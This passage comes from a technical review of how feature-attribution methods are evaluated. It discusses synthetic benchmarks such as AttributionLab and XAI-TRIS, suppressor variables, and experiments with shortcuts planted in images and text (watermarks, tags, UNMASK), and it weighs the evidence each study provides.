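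Many studies skip step 4 and rely on high accuracy instead. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows the risk with a network trained on images that had relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution that left the centre blank would describe this network correctly, yet step 5 would count it as a failure.

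Accuracy can't rule this out, because different rules may fit the same data equally well, as the two thermometer models did. Changing one reading at a time would immediately distinguish those models.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the weights of a network by hand. Their network determines which of several colours covers the most pixels. It recognises a colour such as (255, 127, 0) with one detector each for the red, green and blue values. It adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces anything negative with 0, which gives 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matches. Every pixel of a coloured patch changes the count equally, so the known answer describes the model exactly.

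An attribution method needed an F₁ score of at least 0.5 to pass, which combines the share of credit that falls on relevant pixels with the extent to which those pixels receive credit. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, passed only when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its scores. Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference image and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME scores whole segments of an image, and whether it passed depended on the software that drew the segments. Some of these failures came from settings that users can change, although nobody knows the right reference for a real image.

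Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check evaluations that need no known answer. These evaluations insert or delete pixels in order of their attribution scores and measure the output. The researchers made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, to imitate a trained network on off-distribution inputs. They then compared each evaluation's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking under the known answer, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

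| Evaluation | With erratic responses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With erratic responses, a ranking by Insertion was worthless.

### Answers from the data and answers from the model

The known answer in AttributionLab comes from the model, while in other tests it comes from applying the association criterion to the data. In the two-microphone example, the model-based answer is x₁ and x₂, and the data-based answer is x₁ alone.

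Wilming and colleagues, and the studies that build on their work, test explanations against the data-based answer. In these studies, a false positive is credit given to an input unrelated to the target, even though the model may well use that input.

### The linear suppressor benchmark

Wilming and colleagues turned the microphone problem into images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a sum of three parts:

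x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

Here y is the class, −1 or 1, a is a fixed signal pattern with patches in the upper left and lower left corners, and η is noise correlated across pixels. The distractor pattern d has patches in the upper left and upper right corners, and its strength ρ varies at random from image to image. The upper right corner contains no signal, but a model can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The known answer is the set of pixels where a is not zero.

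Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths λ₁, from 0 to 0.08. They trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each dataset, and accuracy on the remaining 200 rose from chance at λ₁ = 0 to nearly 100% at 0.08.

They scored the explanations in two ways. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel receives a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. PREC90 is the share of pixels above a threshold that are relevant, with the threshold set to exclude at least 90% of the irrelevant pixels. Missing some relevant pixels has little effect on PREC90, which is sensible because a model may need only part of the signal.

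Haufe's pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly at the highest signal strength. SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, even though the classifiers they explained made hardly any mistakes. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned much less importance to the lower left corner, which has signal and no distractor, than to the upper right corner, which has no signal.

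The design made the winning methods likely to succeed. When the classifier is nearly perfect, its output closely follows the class, so the pixels that covary with the output are exactly the known answer, and Haufe's pattern picks out those pixels. The benchmark therefore confirms that the derivations hold for noisy samples and trained models, but it is not an independent argument for these methods. If Wilming and colleagues had scored against the model-based answer, the plain weights would have won by definition.

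PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the average image. This caused no problem here because the signal was in the same position in every image.

### Permutation importance with correlated inputs

Permutation importance shuffles an input's values, which breaks its link to the target and its links to the other inputs. A conditional version preserves the links between inputs by drawing new values from the input's distribution given all the other inputs.

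A small simulated process shows the difference. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and the target is x₁ plus independent noise. x₂ tells us nothing more about the target once we know x₁. We compare the model f = x₁ with h = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which spreads its weight over both inputs much as ridge regression does. The table gives the exact rise in mean squared error, which a large simulation would approach.

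| Version | x₁ in f | x₂ in f | x₁ in h | x₂ in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The ordinary version scores x₂ almost as high as x₁ for h. This correctly reflects h's use of x₂, but the score comes partly from pairs such as x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, which practically never occur. The conditional version gives x₂ a score of zero for every possible model. The error can't change, because the redrawn x₂ has the same relation to x₁ as before and the target depends only on x₁. The zero is correct about the data, since x₂ adds no information about the target once x₁ is known, but it doesn't show that h gives half its weight to x₂.

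Conditional Shapley values err in the opposite direction and assign importance to x₂ even in f. This happens because the Shapley formula includes groups of inputs without x₁, whereas permutation importance always keeps all the other inputs.

Suppressors receive credit under either version. In the microphone example, shuffling x₂ raises the error by 2, and redrawing it given x₁ still raises it by 1. The second microphone helps predict the voice once we know the first recording, so its score stays above zero even when the correlation is kept intact.

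### XAI-TRIS

In the linear benchmark, the signal stays in one place and a weighted sum of pixels is the best classifier. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) added harder tasks. Its 64 × 64 pixel images show T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, which are figures made of four square blocks, on a noisy background.

- LIN: the image contains a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right. The shape's values are added to the background.
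- MULT: the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background values.
- RIGID: a T or an L, with thinner lines, appears anywhere in the image and in any of four rotations.
- XOR: both shapes appear in every image, each with a positive or negative sign. The class depends on whether the signs match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds. The first is white noise, in which the pixels are independent. The second is smoothed white noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, so pixels next to a shape carry information about the noise underneath it and can act as suppressors. The third consists of greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. The known answer is the set of pixels covered by the shape. In LIN and MULT, this set includes both the T and L positions, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

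Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each dataset and adjusted the weight of the signal, α, until the models reached an average accuracy of at least 80%. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network for all four tasks, and also a logistic regression for LIN. They applied 16 attribution methods to test images that all the suitable models had classified correctly. For comparison, they included four maps that use no information about the model: the outputs of two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random values, and the image itself.

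Their main measures penalize omissions less than a count of the top pixels would. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much importance must be moved, and how far, to make a map match the known answer. Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that lies on the known answer. In XOR, the two shapes cover 512 of 4,096 pixels before smoothing, so a uniform map would have an accuracy of about 0.125.

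No attribution method was best in every setting. In most settings, the explanations were worse on correlated noise than on white noise. With correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on RIGID and XOR. The filter responds to sharp edges, which stand out on a smooth background, and it would return the same map for any model. A high score in these settings is therefore not evidence that a map describes the model.

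PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN and XOR but lost much of their advantage on most non-linear tasks, especially RIGID, where the signal moves. Explanations were better for the convolutional network on RIGID, but better for the fully connected network on MULT and XOR. Users choosing between two accurate models would not expect explanation quality to differ this much.

Clark and colleagues attribute the lower scores on correlated noise to suppressors, but they also changed the signal strength, α. For RIGID, α was 0.575 on white noise and 0.375 on correlated noise. For MULT, it was 0.64 and 0.04. Only XOR had the same α, 0.1, on both backgrounds. The RIGID comparison, which they consider the clearest sign of the effect, therefore doesn't separate the influence of suppressors from that of signal strength.

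### PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS

Gjølbye and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison when they tested PatternLocal, their method for converting local weights into covariances. On small XOR images, they held α at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise. Every other method's explanations got worse, while PatternLocal's remained stable. This supports the claims that suppressors damage explanations and that PatternLocal counters their effect.

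In their main experiments, Gjølbye and colleagues used LIN, XOR and RIGID at full size with a range of signal strengths. PatternLocal had clearly lower errors than the other methods on XOR and RIGID, except on RIGID with correlated noise, where it beat the other attribution methods but the edge filters did as well or better.

Suppressors cannot account for all of PatternLocal's advantage. In the sample images, its lead was most visible on white noise, where background pixels contain no information about the noise under a shape. One likely reason is that PatternLocal uses many training images, which averages out random noise in the map.

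Tuning against the known answer also favoured PatternLocal, which had four settings to adjust, while LIME had one and three of the gradient-based methods had none.

### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, investigate another possible fault. An attribution method might credit inputs because they go along with the model's output, even if they did not produce it. Tan and colleagues call this explanatory inversion and measure it with two quantities. Reliance, R, is the correlation between the change in an input's score and the change in the output when one perturbs that input. Faithfulness, F, is the change in output from masking each input, weighted by the scores. The inversion score combines them:

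IS = √( ( R² + (1 − F)² ) / 2 )

It is meant to run from 0, for an ideal explanation, to 1.

Their tests introduce a spurious correlation only after training. In the tabular data, the target depends on two of six inputs, and at test time one of the other four becomes a multiple of the target plus noise. In the image data, a network distinguishes circles from squares, and the test images of squares have a bright pixel added in the top left corner. In the text data, the label depends on whether a sentence contains "apple" or "banana", and 95% of the test sentences containing either word also have an added word such as "peach".

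The inversion score rose in all 15 combinations of model and attribution method. It rose from 25.7% to 42.3% for SHAP on a small neural network with tabular data, but only from 58.0% to 58.5% for LIME on text. Tan and colleagues also compared the attributions on the tabular data directly with the known answer, and found that the cosine similarity between the two fell by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

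That fall is better evidence than the inversion score, which is high even for some correct explanations. Take the model f = 2x. If x changes, its exact marginal Shapley value changes by as much as the output does, so R is 1, the worst possible value. The inversion score is then at least 0.71 for any F, even though the explanation is correct. Tan and colleagues report an inversion score above zero for every method they tested, but this does not show that LIME or SHAP works backwards from the output.

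They also assume that the models ignore the added feature, because training fixed the decision rule before the feature became informative. But a network with a fixed rule may still respond to a bright corner pixel that was absent from its training images, and an attribution that credits the pixel would then be correct. Erasing the pixel from each image and running the network again would show whether the pixel affected the output.

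The proposed fix, Reproduce-by-Poking, alters each input slightly several times without changing the prediction, recomputes the attributions, and takes the average absolute change δ in the input's attribution score. It then divides the original score by 1 + λδ, where λ is a constant chosen by the user, so unstable scores shrink.

The fix lowered the inversion score in every combination. It also reduced the further rise caused by the spurious feature by an average of 1.8 percentage points, although that rise became larger in 4 of the 15 combinations. On the tabular data with the spurious feature, similarity to the known answer improved by 1.6 to 6.8 points.

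The correction does not reduce a wrong score that is stable. The gradients for the two microphones are 1 and −1 everywhere, so δ is zero and the suppressor's score is unchanged.

### Synthetic frameworks from 2026

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise earlier tabular tests for deriving feature importance from a designed formula, regardless of what the model had learned. They instead remove one component of an input and use the change in the trained model's output as the known answer. They take this idea from FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings, and extend it to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They report significant limitations in the nine attribution methods they tested.

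Their definition can reverse the ranking of methods from the linear suppressor benchmark. For the microphone case (3, 2), setting each input to 0 in turn gives a known answer of (3, −2), which marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients match exactly. Haufe's pattern, (1, 0), would score lower because it assigns the suppressor 0.

Removing one component at a time can also give an incomplete answer. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of two coins shows heads, and both coins show heads. Turning over either coin alone leaves the output at 1, so both coins receive an importance of zero even though the output depends only on them.

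In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) examine the scores researchers use to compare heat maps when there is no known answer. They placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same distribution of backgrounds for all six classes. They then calculated how well each score agreed with a heat map's similarity to the shape, using ten attribution methods and four networks.

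Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least. It multiplies the image by the heat map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map with every value set to one leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score, so a ranking based on Average Drop may favour maps that cover too much. ARCC, the paper's own combination of three measures, agreed most. It measures whether the map is compact, whether it stays the same when recomputed on the masked image, and how the output changes when pixels are replaced with values blended from their surroundings.

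These results depend on the known answer correctly describing what the networks use. Domeniconi and colleagues infer from a test accuracy of about 99% that the networks rely on the shapes, and they count any attribution to the background as an error. The uninformative backgrounds rule out one kind of shortcut. But AttributionLab shows that even perfect accuracy does not reveal which pixels a network uses, and XAI-TRIS shows how a background unrelated to the class can still help a model. A network has to use the pixels inside the outline to tell an empty circle from a filled one, and in an empty circle those pixels show the background.

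### Few inputs, simple rules, small models

The data-generating processes in these tests are far simpler than most real ones. In Tan and colleagues' tabular test, two of the six inputs determine the target, and in XAI-TRIS one or two shapes do. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes in RIGID stand out more than objects usually do in practice, because they had to raise the signal strength to make the task learnable. The models are also small. XAI-TRIS uses networks with four main layers or blocks, and Tan and colleagues' text model has two transformer layers. AttributionLab includes no transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

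Rankings can change when the data become only modestly more realistic. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on 7,500 brain images, made by adding artificial lesions to scans of healthy adults. A convolutional network classified the lesions as compact or irregular. In the table, lower values are better, and the mass error is the share of importance outside the lesions. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

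| Method | EMD, all scores | Mass error, all scores | EMD, high scores | Mass error, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

With all scores included, every method except LIME beat PatternLocal, even the edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that readers look mainly at the strongest regions, and by that standard PatternLocal has the lowest EMD. But 83% of its importance still lies outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied greatly between images. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole segments of the scan here, which limits how closely they can match a small lesion. The figures still contradict the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms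 existing methods on both benchmarks.

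## Shortcuts planted in real images and text

Planting a shortcut is a compromise between using simulated images and using real ones unchanged. Researchers add an artefact, such as a stamp on an X-ray, to real images or texts and choose how strongly it correlates with the label. They then train a model, confirm that it relies on the artefact, and check whether the attributions assign importance to it. They can't fully check the attributions for the rest of the image or text, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant inputs there.

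An attribution method can make two errors in such a test. It misses a shortcut if the model relies on an artefact but the explanation gives that artefact little credit. It raises a false alarm if it credits an artefact that the model does not rely on. A test that includes only models with the shortcut can't detect false alarms, so an edge filter would pass it by outlining every stamp.

### Making a model depend on the artefact

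A model may ignore an artefact that predicts the label perfectly, because the original content may predict it just as well. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier test that used dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. A network could classify those images by the animals alone.

The researchers solve this by making the original content less informative. Each label keeps its value with probability r and flips otherwise. They then add the artefact according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every positive image. A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 it can only guess, and the probability of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is below 1 in 10⁴³, so a network that reaches this accuracy must be using the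 artefact.

A network may also use the absence of an artefact, as with the missing shapes in XAI-TRIS. For example, if a watermark appears only on positive images, its absence can help the network identify negative ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to any region that an artefact could occupy as correct, even if the image has no artefact there.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, kept the original labels and directly tested whether networks relied on spurious signals. In one experiment, networks estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and every training image from the pre-puberty class carried a hospital's tag. The researchers took untagged images that a network had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how many the network then classified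 as pre-puberty. If more than 85% switched, they classed the network as reliant on the tag. They classed a network as normal if fewer than 10% switched, for every class and each of the three artefacts they used.

Flipping the labels guarantees that an accurate network uses the artefact, but it largely destroys the original task. The test by Adebayo and colleagues preserves the task but counts only changes in the predicted class, so a network they call normal could still become more or less confident when someone adds the tag.

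### Artefacts that explanations miss

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and one of five artefacts: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. For the 70 networks whose accuracy exceeded 95%, they expected nearly all the attribution to fall within the region that the artefact could change. None of the five methods they tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it placed an average of only 69% of its attribution inside, compared with 40% for a random map.

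Most methods also failed to reflect how the networks changed during training. As a network's accuracy rose, it had to rely more on the artefact, but the credit given to the artefact rose steadily, as expected, only for SHAP with the watermark. SHAP also gave more credit to more visible watermarks, although developers most need help with the less visible ones.

The expectation of nearly 100% is too strict for some of these artefacts. A brightened patch in a photograph is easier to detect by comparing it with its surroundings. A network that subtracts the brightness of the surrounding pixels uses them as suppressors, much as the best model for the two microphones uses the engine recording. An explanation that gives credit to pixels outside the patch can then describe the model correctly. This objection applies less to a watermark, because its shape is recognisable on its own.

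Zhou and colleagues also varied r, so that the original content regained some of its value. One can calculate Shapley values for accuracy with two players, the artefact region (M) and the original content (O). For a network that is always right, accuracy is 1 with M, with or without O, and 0.5 with neither. With O alone it is at most r. The artefact's share of the total is therefore

share(M) = ½ ( (1 − 0.5) + (1 − accuracy with O alone) ) / 0.5 ≥ 1.5 − r

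At r = 0.7, for example, the artefact should get at least 80% of the credit. The credit SHAP assigned to the watermark fell clearly as r rose, but credit to the other artefacts showed no such trend. The formula divides the accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides one output at a time, so the two need not agree exactly.

Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention layer reached 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the half that matched the label came second, its articles received 12.0% of the attention on average, and those in the other half received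 12.6%.

The network could have used the articles despite these figures. It processes the text in both directions before the attention layer, so its internal representation of each word also contains information about the surrounding words, and attention to a noun may pick up the article in front of it. It is therefore a mistake to treat attention to a position as a measure of how much the word in that position contributed.

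Models that select words and then classify the selection did better. In the first version, their selections matched the articles almost exactly. In the harder version, a selector trained by reinforcement learning missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones, which could not help the classifier.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their explanation method before using it to examine a real model. The test is to train a model that has to use a known artefact, then check that the method highlights it. This would catch cases where the method misses an artefact the model uses. To catch false alarms as well, developers would need a second model that doesn't rely on the artefact.

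### False alarms and unknown artefacts

Adebayo and colleagues included such models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and their shortcuts were the tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They compared heat maps by structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical images. The table covers only test images that carry the tag, and each figure is the similarity between a heat map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

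| Method | Hands: network relies on tag | Hands: normal network | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The second and fourth columns should be much lower than the first and third. For the dogs they are nearly as high, and with plain gradients the maps for the normal networks are closer to the tag-only map than the maps for the networks that rely on the tag. Guided backpropagation highlights the tag best when the network relies on it, but also gives the highest figures when the network does not.

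However, the methods failed to detect the blurred background. Even for networks that relied on the blur, similarity to the ideal map was only between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered a developer who doesn't know that the tag exists and looks only at images without it. They measured how similar the two kinds of network's maps were for these images, since similar maps would give the developer no warning. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. They conclude that the methods give no clear sign of an unknown artefact.

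The lower figures only weakly support that conclusion, because Adebayo and colleagues themselves describe values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The maps did differ, but a developer usually has one network and no normal counterpart to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise that, to confirm a suspected shortcut, a developer needs an image that contains the artefact and an attribution for the class that the artefact goes with.

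### A trained classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) soon replied with a more favourable result in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using labelled explanations from 70 networks of each kind. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 50% means that it did no better than guessing.

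The score for Integrated Gradients was between 72% and 83% on one collection of simulated shapes and at least 98% on a second. The score stayed above 50% even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to it. For such images in the second collection, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the maps that a person could use.

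The two papers measure different things, so their conclusions are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues compare how the maps look, while Cardozo and colleagues ask whether any pattern in the maps distinguishes the two kinds of network. Such a pattern need not identify the artefact. For example, a network that learns an easy shortcut may have smaller gradients everywhere, and a classifier could detect that from the overall strength of the map.

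The artefact in the reply is also unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier trains on 140 networks whose labels reveal which ones rely on it. A developer with one suspicious network has no such collection. A fairer test of unknown artefacts would train the classifier on tags and stripes and test it on blur.

Cardozo and colleagues also question the similarity index. Heat maps made of pure noise scored at least 0.965 on all three of the main measures that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed, while the trained classifier scored 51% on the same maps. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to 0 for two random images. The index evidently depends on how one scales the maps and computes it, so its absolute values are hard to interpret. The comparisons within the table above are more reliable because they all use the same procedure.

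### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) investigated false alarms more thoroughly in *Feature salience*. In a famous case, a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and most people took this as proof that the network used the watermark as a shortcut. The researchers wanted to test that interpretation, since the map might have highlighted the watermark simply because it stood out.

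The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a pale, translucent logo with lettering near the top of the image. There were three training conditions:

- Confounded: the watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: it appears on half of each.
- No watermark: it never appears in training.

In each condition, Clark and colleagues trained five small convolutional networks on each of five random splits of the data. They tested every network on new images from each condition. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

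| Training condition | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks use a shortcut. They perform best of the three as long as dogs carry most of the watermarks, but worst once the watermark stops being informative. The balanced networks perform about equally well on every test set.

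Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each map they calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = average importance of a watermark pixel / average importance of any pixel

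The scores are absolute values, so credit for "dog" and credit for "cat" count equally. Without a watermark, the same area had an average RIW between 1.0 and 1.2. With a watermark, the averages were as follows.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | No-watermark networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
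| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Every method assigns the watermark extra importance in every condition, and the most in networks trained without watermarks. The first column would stand out if attributions mainly reflected what is informative, and the balanced networks would score well above the no-watermark ones if attributions mainly reflected suppression. The Laplace edge filter has an RIW of 1.7.

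Clark and colleagues express this as R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test image explains 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while training on confounded rather than balanced images explains only 2% or 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the share for the training condition to between 8% and 31%, mostly because the methods attribute more importance to an unfamiliar watermark than to a familiar one.

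The figure of 2% or 3% exaggerates the similarity between confounded and balanced networks. It pools images with and without the watermark, and the difference between those two groups accounts for most of the variation. The published means and standard errors imply that among watermarked images alone, the training condition explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation for every method except Deconvolution, where the result differs between cats and dogs. Those scores are averages over five networks, so the difference would be less clear to a developer with only one. That developer could also conclude little from an RIW of 1.8 without a balanced network to compare it with.

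A missing watermark was just as hard to detect from the attributions. For a confounded network, an empty area at the top of the image is evidence of a cat, but the methods gave that area only about average importance. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that watermarks were often easier to detect when present than when absent.

### Whether the watermark changes the output

Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, meaning high intensity or contrast in the test image, drives importance largely regardless of the model. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because a watermark that stands out may also change the network's output.

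The watermark evidently affected the no-watermark networks. Their AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 on the balanced test set, where half the images had a watermark, and to 0.847 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Both test sets contain the same photographs and about the same number of watermarks, so the additional fall suggests that the watermark pushed many of these networks towards "cat". If so, an explanation that attributes the prediction to the watermark is correct about the model, even though the watermark was never a shortcut. It would mislead only a reader who took it to show what the network had learned from its training data.

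The balanced networks are a better example of a possible false alarm, since watermarks hardly affected their AUROC. But a stable AUROC could mean either that a network ignores the watermark or that it detects the watermark and subtracts its effect. In the second case, the watermark pixels act as suppressors and the network does depend on them.

Clark and colleagues could have settled this, because they had every test image with and without the watermark. The difference between a network's outputs for the two versions is the watermark's actual effect on that prediction. If RIW were high even where this difference was close to zero, the case for salience would be much stronger. They report the attributions and the AUROC but not this comparison.

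When the watermark stops being informative, the AUROC of the confounded networks falls by 0.133 and that of the balanced networks barely falls, yet the watermark's average importance differs by at most 0.3 between the two groups. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score whether a watermark is a harmful shortcut. Taking absolute values of the scores may hide part of the difference, because confounded networks should consistently treat the watermark as evidence for "dog". An analysis that kept the signs would show whether they help distinguish the two groups.

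The experiment also covers only small convolutional networks and the default settings of the attribution software. Clark and colleagues did not control the cats and dogs in the images, which may have received at least as much credit as the watermark. They got similar results when the watermark appeared in random positions.

### Brightness and the reference value

A further experiment by Clark and colleagues helps explain what salience means here. They reversed the numerical colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures remained the same, and newly trained networks were as accurate as before. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for confounded and balanced networks, and no visible shift for the others. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned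 more importance to the watermark.

Much of this is explained by how the methods are defined, because Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all score a pixel partly by how far its value is from an arbitrary reference. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its reference, which is 0 by default. Gradient SHAP also used a reference of 0, and in networks of this type LRP-ε is close to the gradient multiplied by the input. A pale watermark has values far from 0 in the usual pixel encoding but close to 0 in the reversed one.

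For a planted watermark, the same image without the watermark is a better reference for Integrated Gradients. Every pixel that the watermark leaves unchanged would then score 0, and the remaining scores would add up to the watermark's effect on the output. This doesn't work for an unknown artefact, because nobody can supply the clean version.

A second study replaced the watermark with lightness. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded condition, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline condition, all images had the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained in the confounded condition had an AUROC of 0.968 on confounded images but only 0.643 on balanced ones,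 a much larger fall than with the watermark.

A confounded network uses darkness as evidence for an animal and brightness as evidence for a vehicle, so lightness should receive extra credit in both darkened and brightened images. Every method except Deconvolution gave it more credit in brightened images and less in darkened ones, in all three training conditions. Multiplying by the input would have this effect, since the lightness values of a dark image are close to 0. Deconvolution gave lightness slightly more credit in both kinds of image, and only for the confounded networks. A method that detects shortcuts should produce this pattern, but the difference was small, and Deconvolution showed no comparable advantage with the watermark.

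### Checking suspected shortcuts in text

Researchers can test a suspected shortcut in images simply by adding or removing a tag and running the model again, but deleting a word from a text can change its meaning and therefore the correct label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to handle this difficulty. The method looks for shortcuts that occur naturally in the training data, so researchers don't need to plant any.

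UNMASK is a four-step method that finds possible shortcuts in training data and checks whether a trained classifier uses them. In its main example, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
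2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label, and a second test on separate data has to confirm the association.
3. The classifier runs on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. If it still predicts the usual label unusually often, the pattern remains under suspicion.
4. A language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.

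The final measure is the average change in the classifier's probability for the suspected label:

Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text)

If Δp is clearly negative, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern. They tested ten patterns on each of two older language models and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. BERT used patterns linked to contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both had trained on the same data. On film reviews and similar texts, the method confirmed no shortcuts, which is consistent with the finding that retraining to remove the suspected patterns brought no improvement. For the sentence pairs, retraining based on the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test set designed to expose such shortcuts.

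The rewriting step can still credit a pattern that has no effect on the classifier's output. If a text contains several suspected patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava by default ask the language model to remove them together, and each pattern that disappears is credited with part of the measured effect. If a classifier's output depends on the word "never" but not on sentence length, and the rewritten sentences are both free of "never" and shorter, length will appear to matter too. Conditional removal leads to the same mistake when an input is correlated with another. For comments that people had rated as toxic or harmless, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a stricter version that removes only one pattern and keeps the others.

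## Shortcuts reported in models trained on real data

A researcher who plants a tag in an image knows where it is and can remove it. Ordinary datasets come with no list of possible shortcuts, and researchers often first suspect one when they look at a heat map. They then have to edit the image to confirm the suspicion.

### Horses and a photographer's watermark

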